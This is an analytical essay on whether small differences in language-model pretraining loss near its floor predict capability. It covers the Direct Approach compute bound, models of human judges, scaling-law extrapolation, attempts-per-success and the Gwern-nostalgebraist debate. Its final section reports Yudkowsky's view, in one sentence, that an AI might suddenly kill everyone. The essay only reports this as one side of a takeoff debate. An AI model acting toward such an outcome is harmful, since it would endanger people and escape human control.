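The derivation above treated the average movement per token as a fixed number. For independent samples, such as draws from a bag, the law of large numbers justifies this. But each token depends on the ones before it, so Barnett and Besiroglu assume that text is a stationary ergodic process. Stationary means that the statistics are the same at every position in the text. Ergodic means, roughly, that one long enough text shows everything the source can produce. Under these assumptions, the average converges to L − E by the Shannon–McMillan–Breiman theorem.

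Real text is neither stationary nor ergodic, as Barnett and Besiroglu acknowledge. Liu explains ergodicity with an imaginary speaker of English who, given enough time, says everything, so any passage from one of the speaker's endless speeches appears somewhere in every other. A physics paper never turns into a cookbook, however long it is, so a library resembles a mixture of many speakers. A judge who reads one paper collects evidence at the rate for that kind of paper, which may be much higher or lower than the reducible loss averaged over a web corpus.

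The evidence for stationarity is also weak. Scheibner and colleagues found that the loss per character on web text is still falling after 10,000 characters. Genzel and Charniak claimed in 2002 that the entropy of each word given everything before it stays constant through a document, but *Revisiting Entropy Rate Constancy in Text* (2023) points out that their evidence was indirect. They showed that words become harder to predict from the few words just before them as a document goes on, which must happen if the claim is true but could also happen if it is false.

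If the gap between model and person changes over a document, the formula can be wrong even when the average is right. Suppose a model's reducible loss averages 0.14 nats per token over 2,000 tokens, with 0.5 for the first 200 tokens and 0.1 for the rest. A judge with s = 10 needs 23 nats of evidence and reaches that after 46 tokens, but the formula predicts about 165. If the gap were larger towards the end instead, the judge would need more tokens than the formula predicts.

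In *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023), the forecaster Nuño Sempere raises a different worry about ergodicity. He suggests that texts containing new scientific discoveries may not fit the assumption, since models learn only from texts that already exist. He still considers the assumption a reasonable approximation. That seems fair for ordinary prose, but the method's example of a transformative task requires texts that contain new discoveries.

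### Extending the scaling law

Liu's paper-writing model would need about 4 × 10^34 operations, 2 billion times as many as GPT-4. OpenAI reported that it had forecast GPT-4's final loss on its internal code from models trained with 10,000 times less compute, which is a much shorter extrapolation. Liu's extrapolation is even longer when measured from the runs that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, because GPT-4 used hundreds of times more compute than those runs.

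Small changes in the exponent greatly change the compute needed over such a distance. Lasting 27 times longer, the step from GPT-4 to a full paper, takes 2 billion times the compute with an exponent of 0.154, and 110 million times with 0.178, the exponent from Besiroglu and colleagues' refit. Epoch AI gave each of the two exponents in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula a standard deviation of 0.05. Raising both by that much reduces the figure to 100 million times, and lowering both increases it to 140 billion times.

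The required loss is also too close to the floor to check, because it is 0.005 nats above the floor and the refit's estimate of the floor has a standard error of 0.03 nats.

By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, the best use of 4 × 10^34 operations is a model with 2.5 quadrillion parameters trained on 2.6 × 10^18 tokens. That is about 170,000 times Llama 3's training data, or more than 300 million tokens for every person alive. That much text does not exist, so a developer would have to train on less text, on repeated text or on text from other models, and the fitted law does not describe any of these cases.

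Sempere raised a more basic objection, that the formula could easily fit past data for the wrong reasons. It has four adjustable constants plus a floor, which researchers can estimate only together with those constants. He expected most of the uncertainty to come from whether the scaling laws continue to hold, but he still thought a forecast that assumes they do was worth having.

### The slowed judge

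Barnett and Besiroglu model the human judge in two ways. In the first, the judge makes every update s times too small. In the second, the judge notices only some of the evidence, say one token in ten, and updates fully on that. Both models give the same average, so Barnett and Besiroglu use the first.

Sempere found the first picture irritating, because judges who knew they updated too slowly could simply update faster. He suspected that people also make errors, taking some evidence for a machine as evidence for a person. Suppose a judge takes evidence the wrong way 45 percent of the time. The judge's average movement per token toward the right answer is then a tenth of the ideal judge's, just as it is with s = 10. But each step is as large as the ideal judge's, so the judge who makes errors reaches a verdict only about 40 percent later than the ideal judge and is wrong about 44 percent of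 the time. A slowed judge with s = 10 waits for 23 nats of evidence before feeling 10-to-1 sure, and so takes more than ten times as long as the ideal judge and is wrong only about once in 10 billion tests.

People who are bad at spotting AI text look more like Sempere's judge. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text* (2025) reports an experiment in which hired readers labeled articles as human or AI. Those who rarely or never used language models did poorly but reported high confidence. Five who often used them for writing were accurate, especially when their votes were combined. A single value of s can't describe both groups, so k-performance depends on which group is judging. Language models can also be judges. In *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), GPT-4 and GPT-5 judged the same answers as 3,824 people. If such models become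 better judges, the k-performance of an existing model will fall even though the model hasn't changed.

Liu made the only estimate of s from data, using the 2023 online game *Human or Not?*. Players chatted for two minutes, in messages of at most 100 characters, and then guessed whether their partner was a person or a bot. Each side wrote about 30 to 50 tokens, and players were right 60 to 70 percent of the time, which corresponds to log odds of 0.41 to 0.85 nats. Dividing by the number of tokens gives 0.01 to 0.03 nats of evidence per token. An ideal judge would get 0.14 nats per token from GPT-4, so s is between 5 and 14.

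This estimate is rough because Liu used GPT-4's reducible loss, while *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) reports the 60 percent as the accuracy across bots that ran on several different models. It is also partly circular. Liu divides by the reducible loss in one step and multiplies by it in the other, so the floor cancels out for GPT-4. At 0.01 to 0.03 nats per token, a player needs about 80 to 230 tokens to reach odds of 10 to 1. The prediction that a player needs about 170 tokens to identify GPT-4 is therefore close to a restatement of how players did in the chat game, and only the extrapolation to larger models relies on the scaling law.

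Newer results don't fit a slowed judge, who may take a very long time but is right more often than not. Jones and Bergen's participants picked GPT-4.5 as the person 73 percent of the time when it was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, and no positive value of s would produce a rate above 50 percent. Instructions don't change a model's pretraining loss, but in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* GPT-4's success varied substantially with the instructions it received.

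Sempere also objected that the formula assumes the judge's confidence is only just past the threshold when the test ends. This assumption fails if a model is nearly perfect but has rare, obvious tells, like the malformed hands in some AI images. Suppose a model writes exactly as a person would, except that 1 percent of its tokens are nonsense. Its reducible loss is only 0.01 nats, so the formula gives 230 tokens even for an ideal judge. But one nonsense token is enough to identify the model, so a judge reading its text would stop after about 90 tokens on average. Because compute grows as the 6.5th power of length, an error of this size changes the compute estimate about 400-fold.

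### Only an upper bound

Even without these problems, the number would be only an upper bound on the compute needed, as Barnett and Besiroglu emphasise. Producing work indistinguishable from a person's is sufficient for competence but not necessary. For example, a computer can play Go better than anyone and still play moves that no person would. Sempere described the output as a conditional forecast of an upper bound, and wished that the report had made this more obvious.

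Epoch AI called the bound "soft" because someone may find a more efficient way to automate reasoning than imitating people. It thought the bound was unlikely to be more than a few orders of magnitude too high if models trained to predict text remained the main approach. To correct for this, it multiplied each estimate's distance from 10^25 operations, in orders of magnitude, by 5/7, so an estimate of 10^32 became 10^30. With further assumptions about spending, chips and algorithms, it forecast a 57 percent chance of transformative AI by 2030, with a median of 2029. Epoch AI presented this forecast as an illustration, not its considered view.

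Recent AI-written mathematics papers can be used to test how loose the bound is. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers written by an unreleased model, according to Constantin's *OpenAI maths release* (2026). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the papers form 372 families of related results and that the model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems. Liu had calculated that paper-length scientific work would need 2 billion times GPT-4's compute. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed, but at Epoch AI's rate of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, three years of progress would reduce it only by a factor of about 16, and no developer can have made up the rest with hardware.

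This result is consistent with the Direct Approach, which gives only an upper bound, but it means that for this kind of research the bound was too high by many orders of magnitude, rather than the few Epoch AI expected. The papers didn't have to pass as human work, because OpenAI published them as a model's. The calculation also assumes that the model writes each paper in a single pass, which it didn't have to do here. Most results took an average of about three hours of what OpenAI calls ChatGPT Pro thinking compute. Liu was right that scaling up GPT-4 would not be the way to produce this kind of research.

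### How many attempts one success takes

The OpenAI model produced about 9 families of results for every 100 problems it tried. That rate is very useful in a model if someone can tell which attempts worked, though it might disappoint a human researcher. For tasks like this, the number of attempts needed for one success is a more informative measure than the number of tokens a judge needs. Loss appears to convert into the number of attempts too.

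If the loss on a 1,000-token solution falls by 0.01 nats per token, the total falls by 10 nats. Since the probabilities of the tokens multiply, the model becomes e^10, or about 22,000, times likelier to write that exact solution. If one attempt in 22 million used to produce it, one in 1,000 now does. The factor grows exponentially with length:

| Length of the solution | How much likelier the exact text becomes if the loss falls by 0.01 nats per token |
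|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 2.7 times |
| 500 tokens | 150 times |
| 1,000 tokens | 22,000 times |
| 2,000 tokens | 490 million times |

This arithmetic is exact, but it does not by itself show that a model with a slightly lower loss will solve hard problems with thousands of times fewer attempts, which is how people interpret it.

The first gap is between one text and any correct text. Suppose a model's average loss on a 1,000-token solution is 0.2 nats per token. Its chance of writing that exact solution is e^−200, or about 1 in 10^87. After an improvement of 0.01, it is about 1 in 10^83, and nobody will ever see either happen. If the model solves the problem at all, it does so by writing one of the vast number of other correct solutions. An improvement of 10 nats can come from very different places:

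- The model gets slightly better at guessing the author's wording, for example whether the next sentence begins with "thus" or "so". A gain of 0.1 nats at each of 100 such places adds up to 10 nats, and the chance of a correct solution doesn't change.
- The solution depends on two decisive steps, and the model's probability of taking each one rises from 0.7 percent to nearly 100 percent. That is also about 10 nats, and the chance of a correct solution rises by the full factor of 22,000.

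Both cases are realistic, because most tokens in a text are easy to predict from what comes before and only a few are real choices. The success rate also can't exceed 100 percent, so a model that already solves a problem once in ten attempts can improve by a factor of 10 at most, no matter how much more likely any one solution becomes.

### The average hides the spread

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, studied this conversion mathematically. They assume that the source of the training text could itself solve the task with a reasonable probability, and compare the model with that source over whole responses instead of single tokens. In their simplest result, the number of attempts N that is enough to bring the success rate within ε of the target is roughly

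N ≈ e^(KL ÷ ε)

where KL is the KL divergence summed over the whole response. If the model falls short by 0.01 nats per token over 1,000 tokens, KL is 10, and getting within 0.5 of the target takes about e^20, or 485 million attempts. Halving the shortfall to 0.005 cuts this to 22,000.

However, this guarantee is for the worst case, and two models with the same KL divergence can need very different numbers of attempts. The table below compares two models with a source that always solves every problem. Both have an average KL divergence from the source of 10 nats per solution. Model A is 22,000 times less likely than the source to write any given solution. Model B matches the source on half the problems and is 485 million times less likely to write any given solution on the other half.

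| Attempts per problem | Problems Model A solves | Problems Model B solves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005% | 50% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 50% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 50% |

Model B is far better with 100 attempts, but Model A is far better with 100,000. Chen and colleagues therefore replace the average with the coverage profile, the share of the source's responses that the model is at least N times less likely to write than the source is. They prove that this share determines, up to constant factors, how far short of the target a model falls with about N attempts. In the table, the share for N = 100 is 100 percent for Model A and 50 percent for Model B.

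In experiments on a reasoning task about graphs, the KL divergence grew in proportion to the length of the solution, as the simple formula assumes, but the coverage profile did not get worse with length. The KL divergence also kept improving throughout training, while coverage sometimes deteriorated. Choosing the saved copy with the lowest KL divergence therefore gave a worse model for repeated attempts than choosing by an estimate of coverage. This can happen because a few responses can dominate the KL divergence. In the extreme case, a model that gives zero probability to one response in a thousand has an infinite KL divergence but fails only on that response. The experiments used small models on an artificial task, so they show that the two measures can diverge but not how often they do in practice.

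### Loss on solutions and loss on web text

Loss on actual solutions can still be a good guide. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) tested the Pythia models, which have 14 million to 12 billion parameters, on 128 school mathematics problems from GSM8K and 128 competition problems from a harder test called MATH. Each model made many attempts at every problem. The researchers recorded how often at least one of k attempts succeeded, and compared this with the probability the model gave to the problem's reference solution.

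The two were closely related by a fitted power law whose constants depend on k. On GSM8K, the constants were stable even when the fit included only models with about 100,000 times less compute than the largest one. When the researchers fitted success rates directly to training compute, the constants settled only once the fit included models within a factor of about 100 of the largest. But the two methods' forecasts were about equally accurate, and on MATH the constants of the first law were stable over a much shorter range. The researchers found the close relationship puzzling, since a problem probably has exponentially many correct solutions and the reference is only one of them. A plausible reason is that models that are better at the decisive steps also tend to be better at wording.

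Their results also show that the number of attempts affects how much pretraining helps. With one attempt per problem on GSM8K, ten times the compute removed about a quarter of the shortfall that more compute could remove, where the shortfall is the negative logarithm of the success rate. With 10,000 attempts, it removed more than half. A modest improvement in the base model can therefore matter more to someone who can make many attempts and check them, as is possible in much of mathematics and programming.

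None of this used the loss on web text, which is what scaling laws forecast. The average loss over a web corpus can fall by 0.01 nats because a model has learned more football scores and product names, while its loss on proofs stays the same. The average can also barely change when the loss on proofs falls a lot. If solutions to hard problems make up one token in 1,000 of the validation corpus, and the loss on them falls by 0.1 nats per token, the average falls by only 0.0001 nats, which is too small to notice, even though the model is now e^100 times likelier to write a given 1,000-token solution of that kind.

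## Whether small differences near the floor matter

Suppose one model's loss is 0.05 nats above the floor and another's is 0.04. The gap of 0.01 nats is about half a percent of a typical loss, but it is a fifth of the first model's possible improvement, and by Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents, closing it would take about four times the compute. Estimates of the floor are too uncertain to place any real model this precisely, though the gap between two models on the same text is easy to measure. Whether the second model is noticeably more capable depends on which tokens account for the gap.

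### Ways to gain 0.01 nats

Each row of this table describes a different improvement, and each lowers the average loss by 0.01 nats. The numbers are invented.

| What the better model does | Share of tokens affected | Gain on each, in nats | What a user would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives slightly more probability to ordinary words | 50% | 0.02 | Nothing |
| Guesses a writer's phrasing better, such as "so" rather than "thus" | 5% | 0.2 | Almost nothing |
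| Recalls more obscure names and dates | 0.5% | 2 | Better answers to trivia questions |
| Has 333 extra skills, each needed for one token in 100,000 | 0.33% | 3 | Many tasks that used to fail now work |

In the last row, a model without the skill gives the right token a probability of 5 percent, and a model with the skill gives it a probability of nearly 1. The skill lowers the loss on that token by ln 20, or about 3 nats, but it lowers the average loss by only 0.00003 nats. Ten times the compute would lower the average loss by about 0.04 nats, over a thousand times as much, for a model with a reducible loss of 0.14 nats, which is Liu's figure for GPT-4. The quantization model gave the same result for a language model far from the floor.

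Even a careful measurement of average loss would miss a change this small. If the difference between two models varies from token to token with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, a developer would need about 2.5 billion tokens of test text to measure the average difference to within 0.00001. A test made only of tokens that need the skill would reveal the change with a few dozen examples, but it is hard to know which tokens those are. According to *Physics of Skill Learning*, nobody knows how to divide language modelling into skills, or how often each one is needed in text.

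A low loss does limit how common serious failures can be. Because KL divergence is never negative, a model with a reducible loss of 0.01 nats can have a divergence of 3 nats or more at no more than one position in 300. At 0.14 nats, the limit is about one in 21. These limits don't account for how important the positions are. One in 300 is still about three tokens in a 1,000-token proof, and the failures could all be in proofs, with none in the rest of the corpus.

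### Gwern's case for the last bits

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern argued that "the last bits are deepest", meaning that the final reductions in loss require the most of what people call intelligence. In the essay's example, a hypothetical model with no knowledge needs 8 bits to predict a character. Learning how often letters and spaces occur brings this down to about 5 bits, and learning which words exist brings it to 3 or 4. The model's sentences start to make sense at around 2 bits. The remaining errors concern matters such as whether someone in a story is still alive, and correcting any one of them barely lowers the loss.

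Gwern's example is a 73-character sentence about a woman called Janelle, who eats ice cream because "she" likes sweet things. A model that gave "he" and "she" equal probability would lose one bit at the pronoun compared with a model that predicted "she" with certainty, or 0.014 bits per character over the sentence. Any reader would notice the wrong pronoun immediately. If one sentence in 100 in a corpus depends on a pronoun like this, the average difference is about 0.0001 bits per character. Gwern put later errors, such as a dead character speaking, at less than a ten-thousandth of a bit.

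Gwern compared this with differences between people. Most of what people do is routine, like picking up a mug or climbing stairs, and almost everyone can do it, so an average over all actions would barely distinguish one person from another. People differ much more in rare decisions, and one bad decision among millions can put someone in prison. The comparison shows how a tiny average difference could matter a lot. It gives no reason to think that the difference between two particular models matters in this way, since a gain in predicting phrasing could lower the average loss by the same amount.

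The essay also lists reasons for doubt. Learning to reason from text might take more text than exists, or a model might keep absorbing surface facts without learning anything deeper. Gwern found the argument unpersuasive until GPT-3, which seemed much more capable than GPT-2. The essay says that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but the first figure is in bits and the second appears to be in nats. GPT-2's loss was about 2.3 nats, so the fall was 0.57 nats, or a quarter. This slightly strengthens Gwern's argument, because the same improvement came with a smaller fall in loss than the essay reports. But 0.57 nats is 57 times the 0.01-nat gap in question here, so GPT-3 is evidence about large falls in loss rather than small ones.

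### What else is left to predict

The argument against Gwern also begins with the fact that a good model has already learned the common patterns. Much of what remains may be facts that few people know or care about, and the habits of particular writers. Oh and Linzen's work on reading times suggests this, since large models differ most from human readers on proper names. Some rare tokens with a high loss also require rare skills to predict, while others are noise, such as garbled text and random strings, and the loss alone does not separate the two.

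Common words also account for much of the average loss. *Paloma* (2023), a benchmark that measures loss on many kinds of text, reports that 5 percent of the tokens in a model's vocabulary account for about half of the total loss. A model predicts these common tokens better than rare ones, but each occurs so often that its losses add up to more. A model can therefore lower its average loss substantially by becoming slightly better at predicting "the" and "of".

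Even perfect prediction would have limits. A model at the floor would give every continuation the same probability it has in the writing the model learned from. Given the words "The cure for Alzheimer's disease is", it would continue as people do, by saying that nobody has found one or by advertising a supplement. It would do this even if its parameters somehow held enough biology to work out a cure, because a cure doesn't usually follow those words. A prompt written to look like a medical textbook from the future would mostly lead to fiction, since that is where such passages appear today.

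Early in training, a model's answers become more accurate as its predictions improve, because most writers get basic facts right, such as that water flows downhill. Near the floor, prediction can improve without answers becoming more accurate, because the model has already learned the facts that writers agree on, and part of the remaining gain comes from predicting which mistakes a particular kind of writer will make. A model with slightly higher loss could even be more useful if it applied a sound rule where people usually make mistakes.

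This argument is strong against the idea that lower loss leads to unlimited ability, but weaker against the idea that it leads to the ability of the best writers in the corpus, because predicting an expert's next sentence takes some of the expert's understanding. A model that predicts many experts may also be able to combine more knowledge than any single person has, and reinforcement learning can bring out this ability by rewarding correct answers instead of likely ones. The corpus matters too, since a perfect predictor of scientific papers would have learned different things from a perfect predictor of web forums. But text often fits several explanations of the same events, and a model trained only on text cannot run the experiment that would show which one is right.

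### Four premises

The blogger nostalgebraist, signing as nost (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, reconstructed the argument of Gwern and other enthusiasts as four premises:

1. Loss will keep falling as developers add compute and data, without any new ideas.
2. It could fall all the way to the entropy of text.
3. A model that had learned every pattern in text would have a large share of all human abilities.
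4. Models gain ability fast enough along the way to matter.

nost accepted the first three and denied the fourth. Even if a language model would eventually match people at everything, nobody could say whether that takes ten times more compute or 10^100 times more. In one version of this worry, the important abilities are all in a last sliver of loss just above the entropy, too thin to distinguish from sampling noise.

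On that version, Gwern's claim gives a reason for pessimism about scaling, because if the last bits are the deepest, they also take the most compute. By Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents, going from a reducible loss of 0.14 nats to 0.01 takes about 28 million times the compute, and going to 0.001 takes about 90 trillion times. Gwern's argument therefore supports optimism about scaling only if a good share of the valuable abilities arrive well before the loss reaches its floor.

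Enthusiasts replied that some already had, since GPT-3 was visibly better than GPT-2. nost thought this evidence was poor. Researchers had tested GPT-3 by putting examples of a task in its prompt, and a larger model may do better on such a test because it guesses more reliably what the tester wants. On most tasks, GPT-3 prompted this way did about as well as a fine-tuned BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller. That could mean the prompts failed to bring out most of what GPT-3 could do, or that making the model 500 times bigger had added little.

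Gwern used a more practical measure, the number of attempts needed for one good result. Finding a poem worth showing took 50 to 100 attempts with the largest GPT-2 and about five with GPT-3. nost accepted that larger models fail less often but thought their failures stayed just as senseless. In one GPT-3 plot summary of a Harry Potter film, for example, Dumbledore dies but is later alive in hospital, and the summary ends as a film review.

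The essay also notes that raising the probability of a correct token from 1 to 2 percent lowers the loss by 0.69 nats, the same amount as raising it from 50 to 100 percent. Training therefore rewards improving a very weak skill slightly as much as perfecting a strong one, if text calls for both equally often. nost concluded that models become passable at everything early and then improve at everything gradually. Experience seemed to confirm this, since moving a chatbot from a model with 774 million parameters to one with 1.5 billion made almost no perceptible difference, although several such steps together did.

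Janus, another pseudonymous writer, answered in the comments that gradual improvement on single steps can produce abrupt improvement on long tasks, just as scores for fully correct answers can jump while accuracy per token rises smoothly. If a task has 100 steps that must all be right, raising accuracy per step from 99 to 99.9 percent raises the success rate from 37 to 90 percent. If each step is one token, and the model shifts probability from bad tokens to good ones in proportion to the probability each good one already had, this lowers the loss by 0.009 nats per token, almost exactly the gap in question.

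nost replied that ordinary writing is also a long chain of steps, yet its quality improves smoothly with scale. The abrupt change appears only if the chance of success at each step passes through the right range while the model grows. This limits Janus's point without refuting it. Near the floor, most steps in most tasks may already be far above 99.9 percent, and the model may be getting the few decisive ones wrong for reasons that a slightly lower average would not fix.

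### How the premises have held up

The first premise has held in every published test, but it depends on a supply of text that will eventually run out.

The second premise remains untested, because the floor in a scaling law comes from extending a curve. The essay's unfinished final section was going to discuss an idea from Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan (2020) of how such a curve could mislead. The patterns in text might be like a pancake, wide in some directions and very thin in others. A model would learn the wide directions first, and the loss would appear to level off. Further progress would need a much larger model that can resolve the thin directions, where nost suspected many of the high-level abilities might lie.

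No experiment can test the third premise directly until a model predicts text perfectly. Still, small models predict text better than people do while writing much worse, which shows that abilities need not grow in proportion to predictive skill. nost raised a related problem. Text comes from people who are ignorant of different things, so a good predictor has to make the mistakes a given writer would make. Tests that only prompt a model for the next words can therefore understate what it knows.

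Later evidence bears most directly on the fourth premise, and much of it goes against nost, who expected larger models to remain weak at abstract reasoning and "little" to come of it. The mathematics papers that an OpenAI model wrote in 2026 contradict that forecast. But such models also owe their abilities to reinforcement learning and to reasoning at length before they answer, so their success does not show that falling pretraining loss was enough. Evidence from pretraining alone is less dramatic but still supports the premise. Ten times the compute raised scores on most of the tests that Krajewski and colleagues tried, and Du and colleagues found that exam scores rose after a long plateau. nost had already weakened the claim of gradual progress in a note added before publication, reporting that two of the four tasks in an early presentation of BIG-Bench results improved suddenly at around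 100 billion parameters. According to a second note, nost no longer fully endorses the essay.

None of this evidence comes from near the floor. By the scaling law Liu used, even the largest model in Krajewski and colleagues' study was at least 0.36 nats above the floor. The fourth premise could be true over the range this evidence covers and still be false for the last few hundredths of a nat.

### Which tokens a better model gains on

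A breakdown of one model's loss mostly shows which text is unpredictable, because the loss includes entropy that no model can remove. The difference between two models' losses on the same text is more informative, because the entropy cancels out and leaves the difference in what they have learned. Researchers can sort the tokens into groups and see where the better model is ahead.

In *What Is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-Context Language Modeling?*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied how perplexity relates to scores on tests that require a model to use information from far back in a long text. They identified key tokens, which a strong model predicts much better when it sees the whole text than when it sees only a short stretch before the token. They excluded tokens that were hard to predict even with the whole text. In a collection of government reports, fewer than 10 percent of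 the tokens depended strongly on distant text. The researchers compared nine public models' perplexity on those reports with their scores on three long-context tests. A correlation near −1 would mean that models with lower perplexity reliably score higher.

| Test | Correlation with perplexity on all tokens | Correlation with perplexity on key tokens |
|---|---|---|
| LongBench | −0.18 | −0.96 |
| LongEval | 0.24 | −0.86 |
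| RULER | 0.27 | −0.84 |

Average loss was nearly useless for predicting these abilities, but loss on a small set of key tokens predicted them very well. This result does not contradict the correspondence between loss and scores among models trained on the same data, because these models came from different developers and had different training data, which weakens any link with average loss. The method also needs a separate strong model to choose the key tokens, since the measure did not separate good models from bad ones when each model chose its own.

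A few common words can even reverse a ranking by loss. *SuperBPE* (2025) describes a tokenizer whose tokens can span several words. An 8-billion-parameter model using it had a slightly higher loss per byte than one with an ordinary tokenizer, yet did better on a wide variety of tasks. Much of the ordinary model's advantage came from extremely common, easily predicted words, which SuperBPE often merges into longer tokens. The SuperBPE model also had fewer tokens with a very high loss, and leaving out just three types of token put it ahead by 0.02 bits per byte, or about 0.06 nats over a token of average length. The researchers chose which tokens to leave out after seeing the results, so the exclusion explains the mismatch but does not provide a better general measure.

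Two ways of lowering the average loss can improve predictions on quite different tokens. In *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models*, Hang, Yao and colleagues (2026) started training with smaller random parameters than usual. With two supporting changes to the architecture, this lowered the loss of a 1.5-billion-parameter model by roughly 0.08 nats. Across four billion test tokens, most predictions changed little or got slightly worse, and a minority improved a lot. The gains were largest on fairly difficult tokens, many of which depended on earlier context, and smaller on the very hardest tokens, which were mostly noise. Accuracy rose from 2.7 to 7.6 percent on school mathematics and from 8.8 to 13 percent on general knowledge questions, but did not change on a test of social common sense.

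*Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that enlarging a model's vocabulary lowered the loss on the 2,500 most frequent words but raised it on the 20,000 rarest. The overall loss still fell because frequent words dominate the average. Someone comparing only the averages would see an improvement and miss the higher loss on rare words.

### The order in which models learn

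Gwern argues that a model learns easy patterns first and still has the deep ones left to learn at the end of training. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar claim in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*. They recorded the loss on individual test tokens while a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens of mixed Chinese and English text. For a typical token, the loss stayed high, dropped over a fairly short period and then levelled off. The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to each token's loss and took the middle of the drop as the time the model learned that token.

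On average, the model learned tokens from books, papers and general web pages first, then mathematics and factual text, and finally explicit reasoning, question answering and code. It also learned tokens later when it needed more context to predict them, in some cases more than 256 tokens. This is the order Gwern described. But the model also learned rare tokens late, as expected if the remaining loss is mostly obscure names, so late learning fits both accounts. The median size of the drop was between 0.79 and 0.86 for every kind of text, so a late drop on a line of code lowered the average about as much as an early drop on a line of a novel.

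The fitted curves describe only the main drop for each token and smooth over a lot of noise. Michaud and colleagues found that most tokens in the Pythia models improved at several model sizes, so a single step per token may be too simple a picture. The ordering by domain does not depend much on this. But the run was far from the floor, about half a nat above it by Liu's version of the scaling law, so it shows which tokens a model learns late in a medium-sized run. The last few hundredths of a nat could come from a different mixture of tokens.

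### Loss on particular skills

A developer could measure the loss directly on the text that matters, such as proofs or working code, instead of sorting tokens. Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) did this in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* for 19 sets of questions, some on factual knowledge and some on programming. They trained models of 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine compute budgets and looked for the size that gave the lowest loss on the correct answers at each budget. The best models for factual questions were larger and trained on less text than the best models for programming. The difference persisted when they adjusted for how much of each kind of text was in the training mixture. Their explanation is that facts are harder to compress than code, so storing them takes more parameters.

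This matters for small gaps because the average loss changes very little around the best model size. Suppose that, by Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, the best possible model for a compute budget is 0.14 nats above the floor. With the same compute, a model with 3.4 times as many parameters and correspondingly less training text would be only 0.01 nats worse, as would a model with 3.4 times fewer parameters and more text. Those two models would have almost identical losses, although one is more than eleven times larger. If Roberts and colleagues' pattern holds at that scale, the larger one would be better at factual questions and the smaller one would be better at writing code.

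Other results suggest that such differences are modest. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), models of different sizes, trained with different strategies for expanding the training data, all fell on one curve relating test performance to validation loss. The paper measured performance on hard tests, such as school mathematics and programming, by the loss on the correct answer, and on easier ones by average accuracy over five tests, which can hide opposite changes in different skills. *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations* (2024) measured the loss of many public models on text from thousands of websites. A few underlying patterns accounted for much of the variation, so a model that predicted one site well tended to predict others well. Models from the same family also had similar patterns of loss, as they would if training data and design affected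 the losses.

Individual tokens that carry useful information about ability are hard to find. Wu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks through Perplexity in the Wild*, compared the scores of 32 models on 89 benchmarks with the models' perplexity on each of 8.45 billion tokens of ordinary text. For any given benchmark, perplexity on a small minority of tokens was strongly related to the scores, while perplexity on the vast majority had almost no relationship to them. The average over all tokens can still be informative, because many weak signals can add up to a strong one. Some of the strong relationships may be coincidental, because with 32 models and billions of tokens, some tokens will match any set of scores by chance.

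Near the floor, choosing the text in advance is more reliable. If two models differ by 0.01 nats on web pages, comparing their losses on a few thousand correctly solved problems would show whether the better one is also ahead there. The problems must be newer than both models' training data, and the models should have trained on similar text. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues found that the probability a model gives to a reference solution is closely related to its success rate over many attempts, so a gap on such problems would be stronger evidence of a difference in capability than the same gap on web pages.

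## Loss as the quantity against which takeoff is measured

In September 2021, Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued about takeoff. Christiano expected a gradual one, in which the world economy would double over some four-year period before it ever doubled in a single year. Yudkowsky thought growth could stay near 5 percent a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone. Neither man rested his case on pretraining loss, but readers brought it up in the comments on the published transcript (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021) when they tried to settle whether GPT-3 had been a jump.

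### GPT-3 on the Penn Treebank

Matthew Barnett, who later helped devise the Direct Approach, posted a graph of language models' results on the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text that researchers had long used to compare models. GPT-3 was ahead of the trend by only a year or two of ordinary progress, so he called it a discontinuity, but "not a very shocking one". He suggested that people were impressed mainly because OpenAI had marketed the results well, though he soon withdrew the word "marketing".

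GPT-2's perplexity on this test was 35.8 per word and GPT-3's was 20.5. That is a fall from 5.16 to 4.36 bits per word, or from about 0.95 to 0.80 bits per character. Gwern replied that GPT-3's impact had nothing to do with these numbers. The loss alone does not explain why a model should be useful at 0.80, largely useless at 0.90 and a toy at 0.95. OpenAI had also done little marketing, releasing a paper without even a tweet, and many early reactions were lukewarm. Gwern thought GPT-3 mattered because scaling had kept working when most people expected it to stop, and because abilities had appeared that nobody had forecast from the graph. Gwern then listed questions that the graph could not answer: at what loss a model could break into computers, when it would solve a given benchmark, and how much money another 0.01 bits is worth.

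Barnett answered that he was claiming only predictability, in the sense that a competent observer who extended the trend in 2018 would have expected a model with GPT-3's loss within a few years. Gwern asked him to name anyone who had said in 2018 that GPT-2's behaviour would arrive at 1.5 billion parameters, or that learning from a few examples would follow at a larger scale. Barnett could name no one, and replied that this was a different and far more specific question. He was right, and for the same reason his graph did not answer it.

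Yudkowsky sided with Gwern and called the argument a shell game, in which gradualists point to a smooth loss curve and then expect visible abilities to improve smoothly too. Christiano found this "totally bogus" because he was willing to forecast revenue, jobs or any benchmark Yudkowsky named, so his gradualism did not depend on loss. Another commenter cited work on a Google chatbot in which perplexity had an almost linear relationship with people's ratings of how sensible and specific the replies were, so some visible qualities did improve smoothly as loss fell.

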